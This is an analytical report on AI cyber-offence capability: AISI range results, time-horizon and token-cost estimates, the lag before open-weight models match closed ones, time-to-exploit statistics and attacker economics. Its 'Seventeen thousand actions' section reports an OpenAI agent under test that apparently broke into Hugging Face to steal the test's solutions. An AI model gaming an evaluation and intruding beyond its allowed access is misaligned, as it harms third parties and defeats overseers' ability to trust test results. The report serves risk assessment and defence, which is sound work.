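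Some of the failed attempts could have succeeded with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low number of steps and the newer Mythos Preview at a high number. An attacker using Mythos Preview might therefore gain more by starting again than by extending a stalled attempt.

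### A range without a planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and machines running software that blocks malicious programs. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI planted no attack path for it to follow.

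GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

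The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The figure of about $50 in some news reports is the cost of the fastest run. Sol never solved the range, so there was no cost of success to track, and no gradual decline to observe, until the month when the models began solving it every time.

A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. Help Net Security lists other limits: no security team watched the network, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections for stored credentials, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation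 or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Separate tests by Irregular suggest that evading defenders is a different problem from carrying out an intrusion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run of the simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94%. In the tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. A cyber range without active defenders may therefore show a large improvement from one model to another even when both are about equally good at evading detection.

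AISI nevertheless regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. That is reasonable as a claim about the models' ability, but $168 could still be far too low an estimate of the cost for an attacker who has no inside access and faces a security team.

### What a cyber time horizon measures

The results from a single range can jump from nothing to everything. To see a trend, evaluators need many tasks of different lengths, from which they can estimate a time horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes the usual method. Evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person and how often the model solves it, then fit an S-shaped curve of the form

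ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

Each doubling of t lowers the log odds on the left side by b. If b is 0.69, each doubling halves the odds, so a model that solves 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) would solve 67% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour and its 50% horizon four hours, so horizons can be compared only at the same success rate.

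AISI uses an 80% success rate and gives the model 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI leaves out the ranges because there are too few to fit a curve. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would solve 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

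A model's horizon is how much work it can do before a person has to step in, which a cost in dollars doesn't measure. If a model can do only ten-minute pieces of an intrusion, somebody with the skill to connect them must supervise it, however cheap each piece is. A longer horizon reduces the need for that person. The horizon stays the same when a seller cuts its prices, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could afford the work, and two models with the same horizon may have very different prices.

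The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a long task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success may decline with task length because a model risks failing at every moment, or because longer tasks are harder in other ways, and that a curve fitted across different tasks can't distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to do that. A time horizon therefore doesn't show whether an agent that has already spent ten hours on an intrusion has become more likely to finish it.

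Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks used by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, some of the early doublings in AISI's trend required less improvement in the models than the later ones.

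### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raised the estimated growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. The new estimate rests on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

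Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When a model hardly ever fails, the data can't show at what task length its success would start to decline. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an exception or part of a faster trend.

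The token limit also affects the estimate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a higher limit. Raising the limit increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

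The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the large budget and 67 to 91 days with the small one. Both are much shorter than the February estimate of 4.7 months, even though that estimate also used 2.5 million tokens. They probably differ because of the choice of models, since the later analysis covers only one year and the February estimate predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Applying the 60% to the February estimate would therefore combine two different trends.

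The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation if the suite's longest task still takes 12 hours. AISI had earlier written that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Its later analysis used a statistical method that gives a finite answer even then, but that answer depends partly on the method. The finding that a small budget understates what recent models can do is much more certain than the number of hours. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

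### From human time to tokens

Longer tasks cost more, and AISI has estimated how much more. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it compared the human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task. The relationship was a power law,

tokens = A × (human time)ᵏ

where A is a constant and k was between about 0.7 and 1.0. With k at 1, ten times as much human work takes ten times as many tokens. With k at 0.7, it takes about five times as many.

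No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If work that takes an expert 20 hours needs at least 30 million tokens, an intrusion that takes an expert 200 hours would need at least 150 to 300 million. At $0.85 per million, the cost of AISI's Opus runs, those tokens would cost about $130 to $255. The cost of tokens alone would therefore not make a long intrusion unaffordable.

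AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Taken literally, these figures rise much faster than they would under its power law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with k at 1, the hour-long task should take only 60 times as many tokens, but in the example it takes about a thousand times as many. The figures are best read as very rough orders of magnitude.

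The power law describes the cheapest successes, but an attacker also pays for failed runs. If a model finishes 60% of 20-hour intrusions and each doubling of length halves its odds of success, as in the example above, it would finish about 13% of 200-hour intrusions. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, ten times as much work would then raise the expected cost per success 23 to 46 times. A more reliable model would reduce this cost even if it used just as many tokens per run. According to McFadyen and colleagues, newer models have improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, though they also used fewer tokens on cyber tasks.

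Tasks that no agent solved are missing from AISI's data too. If these are mostly long tasks that would have needed many tokens, cost rises more steeply with task length than the power law suggests.

According to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a model may cost more to run because it now does work that would take a person longer, or because it uses more compute for the same work. AI has become more expensive relative to human labour only in the second case. A record of dollars per intrusion should therefore include how much expert time each intrusion represents. Otherwise, a shift from attacks that would take an expert 20 hours to attacks that would take 200 would look like a rise in the cost of the same attack.

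### When the provider loses control

The seller of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and AISI notes that the developer can't reverse the release. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long the company that first offers a capability can control access to it.

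AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real lag may be somewhat shorter.

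Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July, and completed the range once in ten attempts. The lag between the two models' first completions was just over three months, but Kimi K3 was still less reliable than Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 was much further behind the strongest models at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which contains 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On average, the strongest models wrote exploits that could run any code they chose for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did so for none. It could get through a small network with planted weaknesses but could not write a full exploit for a well-protected browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from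 attempting either task.

Using a single lag for "cyber capability" can therefore place the loss of control too early for one kind of attack and too late for another. AISI says open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to those shown in the Zero Energy test in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Defenders could use 2027 as a planning date, though the recent lag may not continue.

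### Attackers without expertise

Access to a capable model matters most if it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before. RAND, a US research organisation, first tested this with people. It gave novices and more technical participants eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of exercise used in Cybench, with chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

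Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

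Researchers stood in for novices in the new test, but they knew that the challenges were solvable and could recognise when an agent was stuck. The study shows that writing the instructions no longer requires expertise, which is a large change in less than a year. It is less certain whether novices would choose a suitable target and persist until they succeeded. The new test also used newer models and replaced chatbots with agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

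One of the agents used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a real danger, because an attacker's agent could build on an earlier break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up. At least one run also cost less than it would have on a fresh system, although with a total below $20 the difference can't have been large.

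### Seventeen thousand actions

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was not misuse, but it indicates how much work an agent may need to do to break into a real company. OpenAI was testing the agent on ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believes the agent broke in to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with the last two and a half spent inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, but together they gradually opened a route. An attempt can therefore succeed despite many failed actions if nobody stops it.

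Converting the number of actions into a price requires knowing how many tokens each action used. If the agent read 5,000 tokens per action, the intrusion would have used 88 million tokens and cost about $75 at the Opus rate of $0.85 per million. At 50,000 tokens per action, it would have cost about $750. Hugging Face could reconstruct only the actions recorded in the logs, so the actual number may be higher.

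Even so, the count is a useful check on evaluators' limits. Irregular's large-budget tests stopped at 1,000 turns. If one action is about one turn, a single agent under that limit would have stopped before completing 6% of this intrusion, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure.

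## How quickly vulnerabilities are exploited in practice

If AI makes exploits quicker and cheaper to write, attackers should start using newly disclosed vulnerabilities sooner. Security companies have tracked this delay, called time to exploit, for years. Their figures have fallen sharply, but the companies measure different intervals, and most of the fall in the longest series came before AI agents could do much of the work of writing exploits.

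### Where the clock starts and stops

Time to exploit is the date of a vulnerability's first observed exploitation minus a start date, which can be the date of the patch, the public disclosure or the publication of the CVE entry. These start dates can be weeks apart. For example, CISA listed Copy Fail as exploited 30 days after the patch but only two days after public disclosure.

The end point also varies. Some companies measure the time until the first attempt against any system, and others measure the time until a confirmed break-in or an official listing.

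The interval is negative if the attack comes before the starting event. For example, if attackers first exploit one vulnerability 30 days before its patch, another 11 days before and a third 20 days after, the average interval is (−30 − 11 + 20) / 3, or −7 days.

A negative time to exploit depends on the vendor as well as the attacker. If an attacker first uses a zero-day on 1 June and the vendor patches it on 11 June, the time to exploit is −10 days. If the vendor takes until 1 July, the time to exploit is −30 days, which looks like faster exploitation even though the attacker acted on the same day. Only the delays for n-days measure how quickly attackers turn a patch into an attack.

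### From 63 days to minus seven

The longest series of average times from patch to exploitation comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives the averages up to 2022, SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the 2023 average, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the averages for 2024 and 2025.

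| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The −7 figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* but describes 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Kutscher (2026) presents it as a sign that attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists. He adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

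The 2023 average covers 138 vulnerabilities disclosed that year, of which attackers exploited 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days. Mandiant's definition of a zero-day excludes products that are no longer supported, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post by the Google community manager matthewnichols (2024). CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that victims and vendors often do not publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter. Errors of a few weeks could greatly affect a change from −1 to −7 days, though they matter little to a fall from 63 days to 5.

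Zero-days also made up 70% of the sample in 2023, up from about 62% in 2021 and 2022, which lowers the average even if attackers are no faster. For example, if zero-days average −10 days and n-days average 60, the larger share of zero-days cuts the overall average from about 17 days to 11. The larger share probably does not explain the whole fall from 32 days to 5. For that, the zero-day and n-day averages would have to be about 340 days apart, but attackers exploited nearly all the n-days of 2023 within six months. This reasoning assumes that Mandiant treated zero-days the same way in both periods. The earlier fall from 63 days to 32 had little to do with the mix, since the share of zero-days hardly changed.

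Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting n-days. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers were exploiting them sooner after disclosure, most often within a month of the patch.

### A lower median with fewer immediate attacks

VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a CVE entry, which it treats as the moment when defenders usually learn of a flaw, to the earliest evidence of exploitation. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers sped up. But the share of vulnerabilities exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, which suggests the opposite.

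The two figures describe different parts of the same distribution. VulnCheck's counts for 2025, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and for the first half of 2026 work out as follows:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 vulnerabilities) | First half of 2026 (495) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
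| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

Immediate attacks and very late ones both became less common. The median fell because more of the vulnerabilities were between a month and a year old and fewer were older than that. The share exploited by the 31st day, including those exploited before publication, rose only from 38.0% to 38.6%. The 40-day fall in the median is therefore weak evidence of any change in the first month, when defenders are hurrying to install a new patch.

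The growth in CVEs may account for some of the fall in median age. VulnCheck reports that 45% more CVEs came out in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of vulnerabilities in their first year and another 1% in their second. With 1,000 new vulnerabilities every year, half of the newly exploited ones are under a year old. If the number of new vulnerabilities doubles to 2,000, that share rises to two thirds, and the median age falls even though attackers don't exploit any vulnerability sooner. However, more new CVEs should also have raised the share exploited on or before publication, so growth cannot be the only cause.

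The people who assign CVE numbers can also influence that share. If somebody notices attacks on a flaw that has no CVE and then requests one, the flaw counts as exploited before publication, even if its patch came out months earlier. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the vulnerabilities in its 2025 count and 34 of those in its 2026 count. It cautions that exploitation on the day of publication does not always involve a zero-day.

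### Why Rapid7's median is only five days

*Speed is no longer the advantage* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 between 2024 and 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

A few long delays can produce such a gap between mean and median. Delays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 127 days have a median of 5 and a mean of about 29. Removing the longest delay lowers the median only to 4, but it lowers the mean from about 29 to 4. One old vulnerability can therefore change the mean far more than a real change in attackers' speed would.

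CISA can also list a vulnerability long after attackers begin exploiting it. It listed the MONAI Label flaw more than ten weeks after Amazon saw AI agents exploit it, and VulnCheck often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before CISA lists a vulnerability. Rapid7's interval includes the time evidence takes to reach CISA and the time CISA takes to act on it, so the median would fall if CISA worked faster, even if attackers did not.

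Much of the difference between Rapid7's 5 days and VulnCheck's 80 comes from which vulnerabilities each company counted. CISA added 245 vulnerabilities to its catalogue in 2025, most of them in products that federal agencies use widely. VulnCheck added 884 to its own, including many in WordPress plugins. Plotting 80, 5 and −7 days on one chart would show a steep fall that none of the three companies has measured.

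### Recent vulnerabilities can show only short delays

A vulnerability published three months ago cannot yet have a time to exploit of two years. This is called truncation, and it makes recent vulnerabilities look as if attackers reached them faster. Suppose that every year five vulnerabilities come out on 1 January, and that attackers always exploit them after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 700 days. An analyst who looked at the records on 30 June 2026 would find:

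| Published on 1 January | Delays visible so far (days) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10, 30, 100, 300, 700 | 100 | 228 |
| 2025 | 10, 30, 100, 300 | 65 | 110 |
| 2026 | 10, 30, 100 | 30 | 47 |

The mean falls by almost 80% over two years, although the attackers behave in exactly the same way each year.

Mandiant's series could contain this error. Its analysis of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 came out in October 2024, so a vulnerability disclosed in December 2023 could show a delay of at most ten months. Yet 36% of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's 2025 count were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. VulnCheck's medians largely avoid the problem because VulnCheck groups vulnerabilities by the date of that evidence rather than the date of publication.

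A fair comparison of vulnerabilities by publication date allows the same amount of time for exploitation in every group. In the example, attackers exploit two vulnerabilities from each of the three years within 31 days, so a 31-day count correctly shows no change. Garrity (2026) made this kind of comparison for VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, grouping CVEs by the half-year of publication. He found evidence of exploitation within 31 days for about 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in his figure for 2024 and 194 for 2025. By this measure, attackers have not yet become faster at exploiting vulnerabilities in the first month.

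### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, show how a leak can speed up exploitation. The security firms Calif and Wiz found them in August 2026, in collaboration with an OpenAI project, and the PHP Foundation planned to release patches on 21 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some information about the flaws on 20 October. At about 2 am GMT the next day, 12 hours before the planned disclosure, exploits began to reach Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks.

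More exploits appeared within hours of the patches. If the leak prompted the earlier exploits, it caused attacks to begin half a day before the patch instead of a few hours after it. Attackers may not need much information to exploit a flaw before it is patched. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents found an exploit for a different flaw when he had only a rough idea of the problem.

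But the leak cannot explain the first attack. Amazon found an attempt from 17 October, three days before the leak. Its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), states that it is unclear how the attacker obtained the information. A demonstration video and some patched software were also released too early, but according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, none of the known leaks explains an attack on 17 October. Amazon found the attempt only when its analysts searched old records on the day of disclosure, Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* reports. Without that search, the recorded time to exploit would be about −12 hours instead of −4 days.

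The choice of starting event changes the measured time even more. Calif reported its findings to PHP's developers on 11 August, 67 days before the first attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. The first known attack came about two years after that discovery.

The measured time to exploitation also depends on whether failed attempts count. Amazon could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there had been millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. The security company Sophos had reported a successful breach but withdrew the claim that day, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

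Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes later, confirmed break-ins, in a campaign made public on 26 October in which attackers took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. CISA listed the flaws the same day. The time to exploit is therefore −4 days if an attempt counts as exploitation, and may be as long as 5 days if the attack has to succeed. The second figure could still fall if earlier break-ins come to light. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later.

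### Has AI shortened the interval?

Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell by 70 days between 2018–2019 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had occurred by 2023. The test in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of 15 known vulnerabilities was not published until 2024. AI agents therefore cannot have caused most of the fall, although they may have contributed to the rest.

Very fast attacks do not prove that AI was involved. In December 2025, two Chinese state-linked groups began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its publication. They had public proofs of concept to start from, so they did not need a model to write one. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* (2025) describes another attacker who made 116 requests over 52 minutes while trying to get an exploit to work. That attacker could have been an AI agent or a patient person.

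Public exploits offer a rough test of whether cost is the main obstacle for attackers. Working code costs almost nothing once it is online, so if cost were the main obstacle, attacks should come soon after an exploit's release. Mandiant found no consistent correlation in its 2023 data between the release of a public exploit and the timing of its use. The test is weak, however, because much public code does not work. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most of the public PHP exploits were unreliable on real systems, and that many were "vibe coded", meaning a model had written them with little human checking.

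CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, argues that the time from a patch to a working exploit is shrinking for structural reasons. Amazon considers AI tools an important factor because they speed up the analysis of vulnerabilities and let people with less technical knowledge write exploits. This is plausible, given that Quantro's agents needed a median of 11 minutes per exploit. Hacktron's tests on the PHP flaws also support it. An exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another, but frontier models adapted it to a new target in hours. The open-weight models that Hacktron tested failed to do this.

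These results show that AI could shorten the interval, but attributing a real attack to AI requires evidence from the attacker's side. In the firewall campaign, investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Amazon has since obtained better evidence from its honeypots. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 they captured requests from AI agents that included the agents' operating memory, the working notes of real criminal campaigns. With enough of these records, researchers could compare how soon AI-run attacks and other attacks follow a patch, although the records would cover only agents that sent their notes to a honeypot.

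Researchers could also compare the delay between patch and attack for different kinds of software. In laboratory tests, AI agents have had the most success with open-source programs that can be installed automatically, while commercial network devices are much harder to obtain and test. If AI is speeding up exploitation, the delay should shrink first for the open-source programs, after the release of models that can exploit them. If the delay shrinks equally for both, faster reporting or a change in the catalogues would be a more likely cause.

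## Why cheaper attacks need not mean more attacks

AI agents can now write some exploits for a few dollars, yet attackers exploit about as many vulnerabilities in the first month after publication as they did in 2024, possibly because the price of an exploit was never their main obstacle. Criminals who want money also need enough victims to cover the cost of an attack, and many already have tools that make money.

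### The attacker's profit condition

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice facing such criminals with a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

An attack makes money only if the number of victims exceeds the cost of the attack divided by the profit per victim. At $10 per victim, an attacker needs 5,000 victims to break even on an exploit that costs $50,000, but only 50 on one that costs $500.

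Less popular software is usually easier to break into, but attackers have mostly targeted popular software because much of the work is the same however many people use a program. The attacker has to understand the code either way. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

Small targets become worth attacking when the cost of an exploit falls. Suppose a program has 2,000 users, an attacker can reach one in ten of them, and each victim brings in $10. The attack brings in $2,000, so the attacker loses $48,000 if the exploit costs $50,000 and makes $1,500 if it costs $500.

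For many other attacks, the same price cut doesn't change whether they make money. An exploit that reaches 100,000 victims brings in $1 million, so it was already profitable at $50,000. One that reaches 20 victims still loses money at $500. The cut makes an attack profitable only if it reaches between 50 and 5,000 victims, and even then an attacker with limited time may prefer a bigger target.

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined them all for $270 and found 54 possible flaws. The researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity, at a cost of $90 per high-severity flaw. They still judged such attacks unprofitable at 2025 prices.

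That judgement seems right for 2025, mainly because the $270 did not cover checking the model's reports. The model could not produce working demonstrations, so the researchers checked all 54 reports by hand. If each check took half an hour at $100 an hour, a severe flaw would have cost $990, or about $1 per user for an extension with 1,000 users. Newer agents can do much of this checking themselves, as Quantro's and depthfirst's did, so the judgement may no longer hold.

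The formula also covers only attackers who want money. An intelligence service may want information from a single victim. If it can pay far more than $50,000 for that information, the cost of an exploit wasn't preventing the attack, and lowering it removes no obstacle.

### Two flaws in 2,849 smart contracts

In most experiments, researchers can measure what an attack costs but have to guess what it would earn. Smart contracts are an exception. They are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so researchers can copy the blockchain, run an exploit on the copy and count the money it steals.

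In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in October 2025 with 2,849 recently deployed contracts that had no known vulnerabilities. They ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract, and both agents found two new flaws. The GPT-5 agent was cheaper, at an average of $1.22 per run:

| | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
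| API cost | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Margin | $218 | $109 |

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can be profitable even with low success rates, because each attempt costs so little. This scan supports their argument. Each run cost $1.22 and each flaw was worth $1,847, so the scan would break even if about one run in 1,514 succeeded. The actual rate was one in 1,425, just above break-even.

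However, a 7% rise in the price of the API would have eliminated the profit. Two flaws are also too few to predict what another scan would earn. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of flaws is about 0.2 to 7, or $450 to $13,300 in revenue at the same average per flaw.

The margin also leaves out the human work of building the agent and choosing the contracts. At $100 an hour, $218 pays for about two hours of that work. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts and kept only those with public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, among other conditions.

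Other people were looking for the same flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money put at risk by one flaw, worth about $2,500 in the simulation. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. Someone who had paid for the whole scan and collected only that $1,000 would have lost nearly $2,500 overall.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply, for two reasons. Attackers could screen out unpromising contracts before running an agent, and the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. The first reason is stronger. In this scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, so making only the successful runs cheaper would hardly change the total cost.

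Smart contracts are unusual because a working exploit can move money straight to the attacker. The code is public, and no person has to approve a payment. With most other software, the attacker still has to find something valuable and then sell it or extort a payment. The scan therefore shows that an agent can earn slightly more than its API bill where those steps are unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about profits elsewhere.

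Even for smart contracts, revenue depends mainly on how much money the victim holds. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between how complex a contract's code was and how much attackers had stolen from it. They also tested ten models on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models' best exploits took $4.6 million in simulation, 92% of it from two of the 19 contracts they exploited. The leading models' revenue doubled every 1.3 months, but this may largely reflect when they first exploited those two contracts.

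### Attackers who keep what works

A new exploit may be profitable by itself but not worth writing if the attacker has an old one that still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) developed a theory of this choice in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. The theory covers criminals who attack large numbers of machines, not groups that pick a few valuable targets. Writing an exploit has a high fixed cost, while reusing it costs almost nothing. The exploit earns less as the owners of vulnerable machines install patches, and the attacker replaces it only when it has lost enough of its value.

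Suppose an exploit earns $10,000 a month at first, and patching halves its income every six months. It would earn about $87,000 over its whole life. A new exploit for the same machines would start again at $10,000 a month, but the attacker would give up whatever the old one still had to earn. The gain from switching after t months is therefore

gain = $87,000 × (1 − 2^(−t/6))

The gain exceeds the cost only after about seven and a half months if the new exploit costs $50,000, but after a day and a half if it costs $500. The more general model of Allodi and colleagues also accounts for the attacker's preference for early income and for exploits that reach different machines. It predicts that attackers will normally use a single exploit for each version of a program, because a second one would reach few additional machines.

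The model was tested on 2.3 million records from the security company Symantec, collected in 2013. Each record describes a pair of successive attacks on similar machines and the time between them. The second attack usually used the same exploit as the first. Attacks on a new vulnerability became more likely than repeats only when the two attacks were about 800 days apart, and even at 1,000 days, about 20% used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred vulnerabilities that were easy to exploit.

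For most kinds of software, attackers rarely used two different exploits against the same version, as the model predicts, although the results for servers were unclear. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used exploits for both. The public exploit code for one flaw was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to write.

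The records are old and come from one company. Security software that recognises known attacks may also miss new ones, which would make attackers seem to reuse old exploits more than they did. Allodi and colleagues offer two other explanations for the pattern. Only a few people may have had the skill to write exploits, or attackers may have had trouble finding suppliers for the other things an attack needs.

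The effect of AI depends on which explanation is correct. AI agents can relieve the shortage if skill was scarce, but cheap exploits would help much less if suppliers were the problem.

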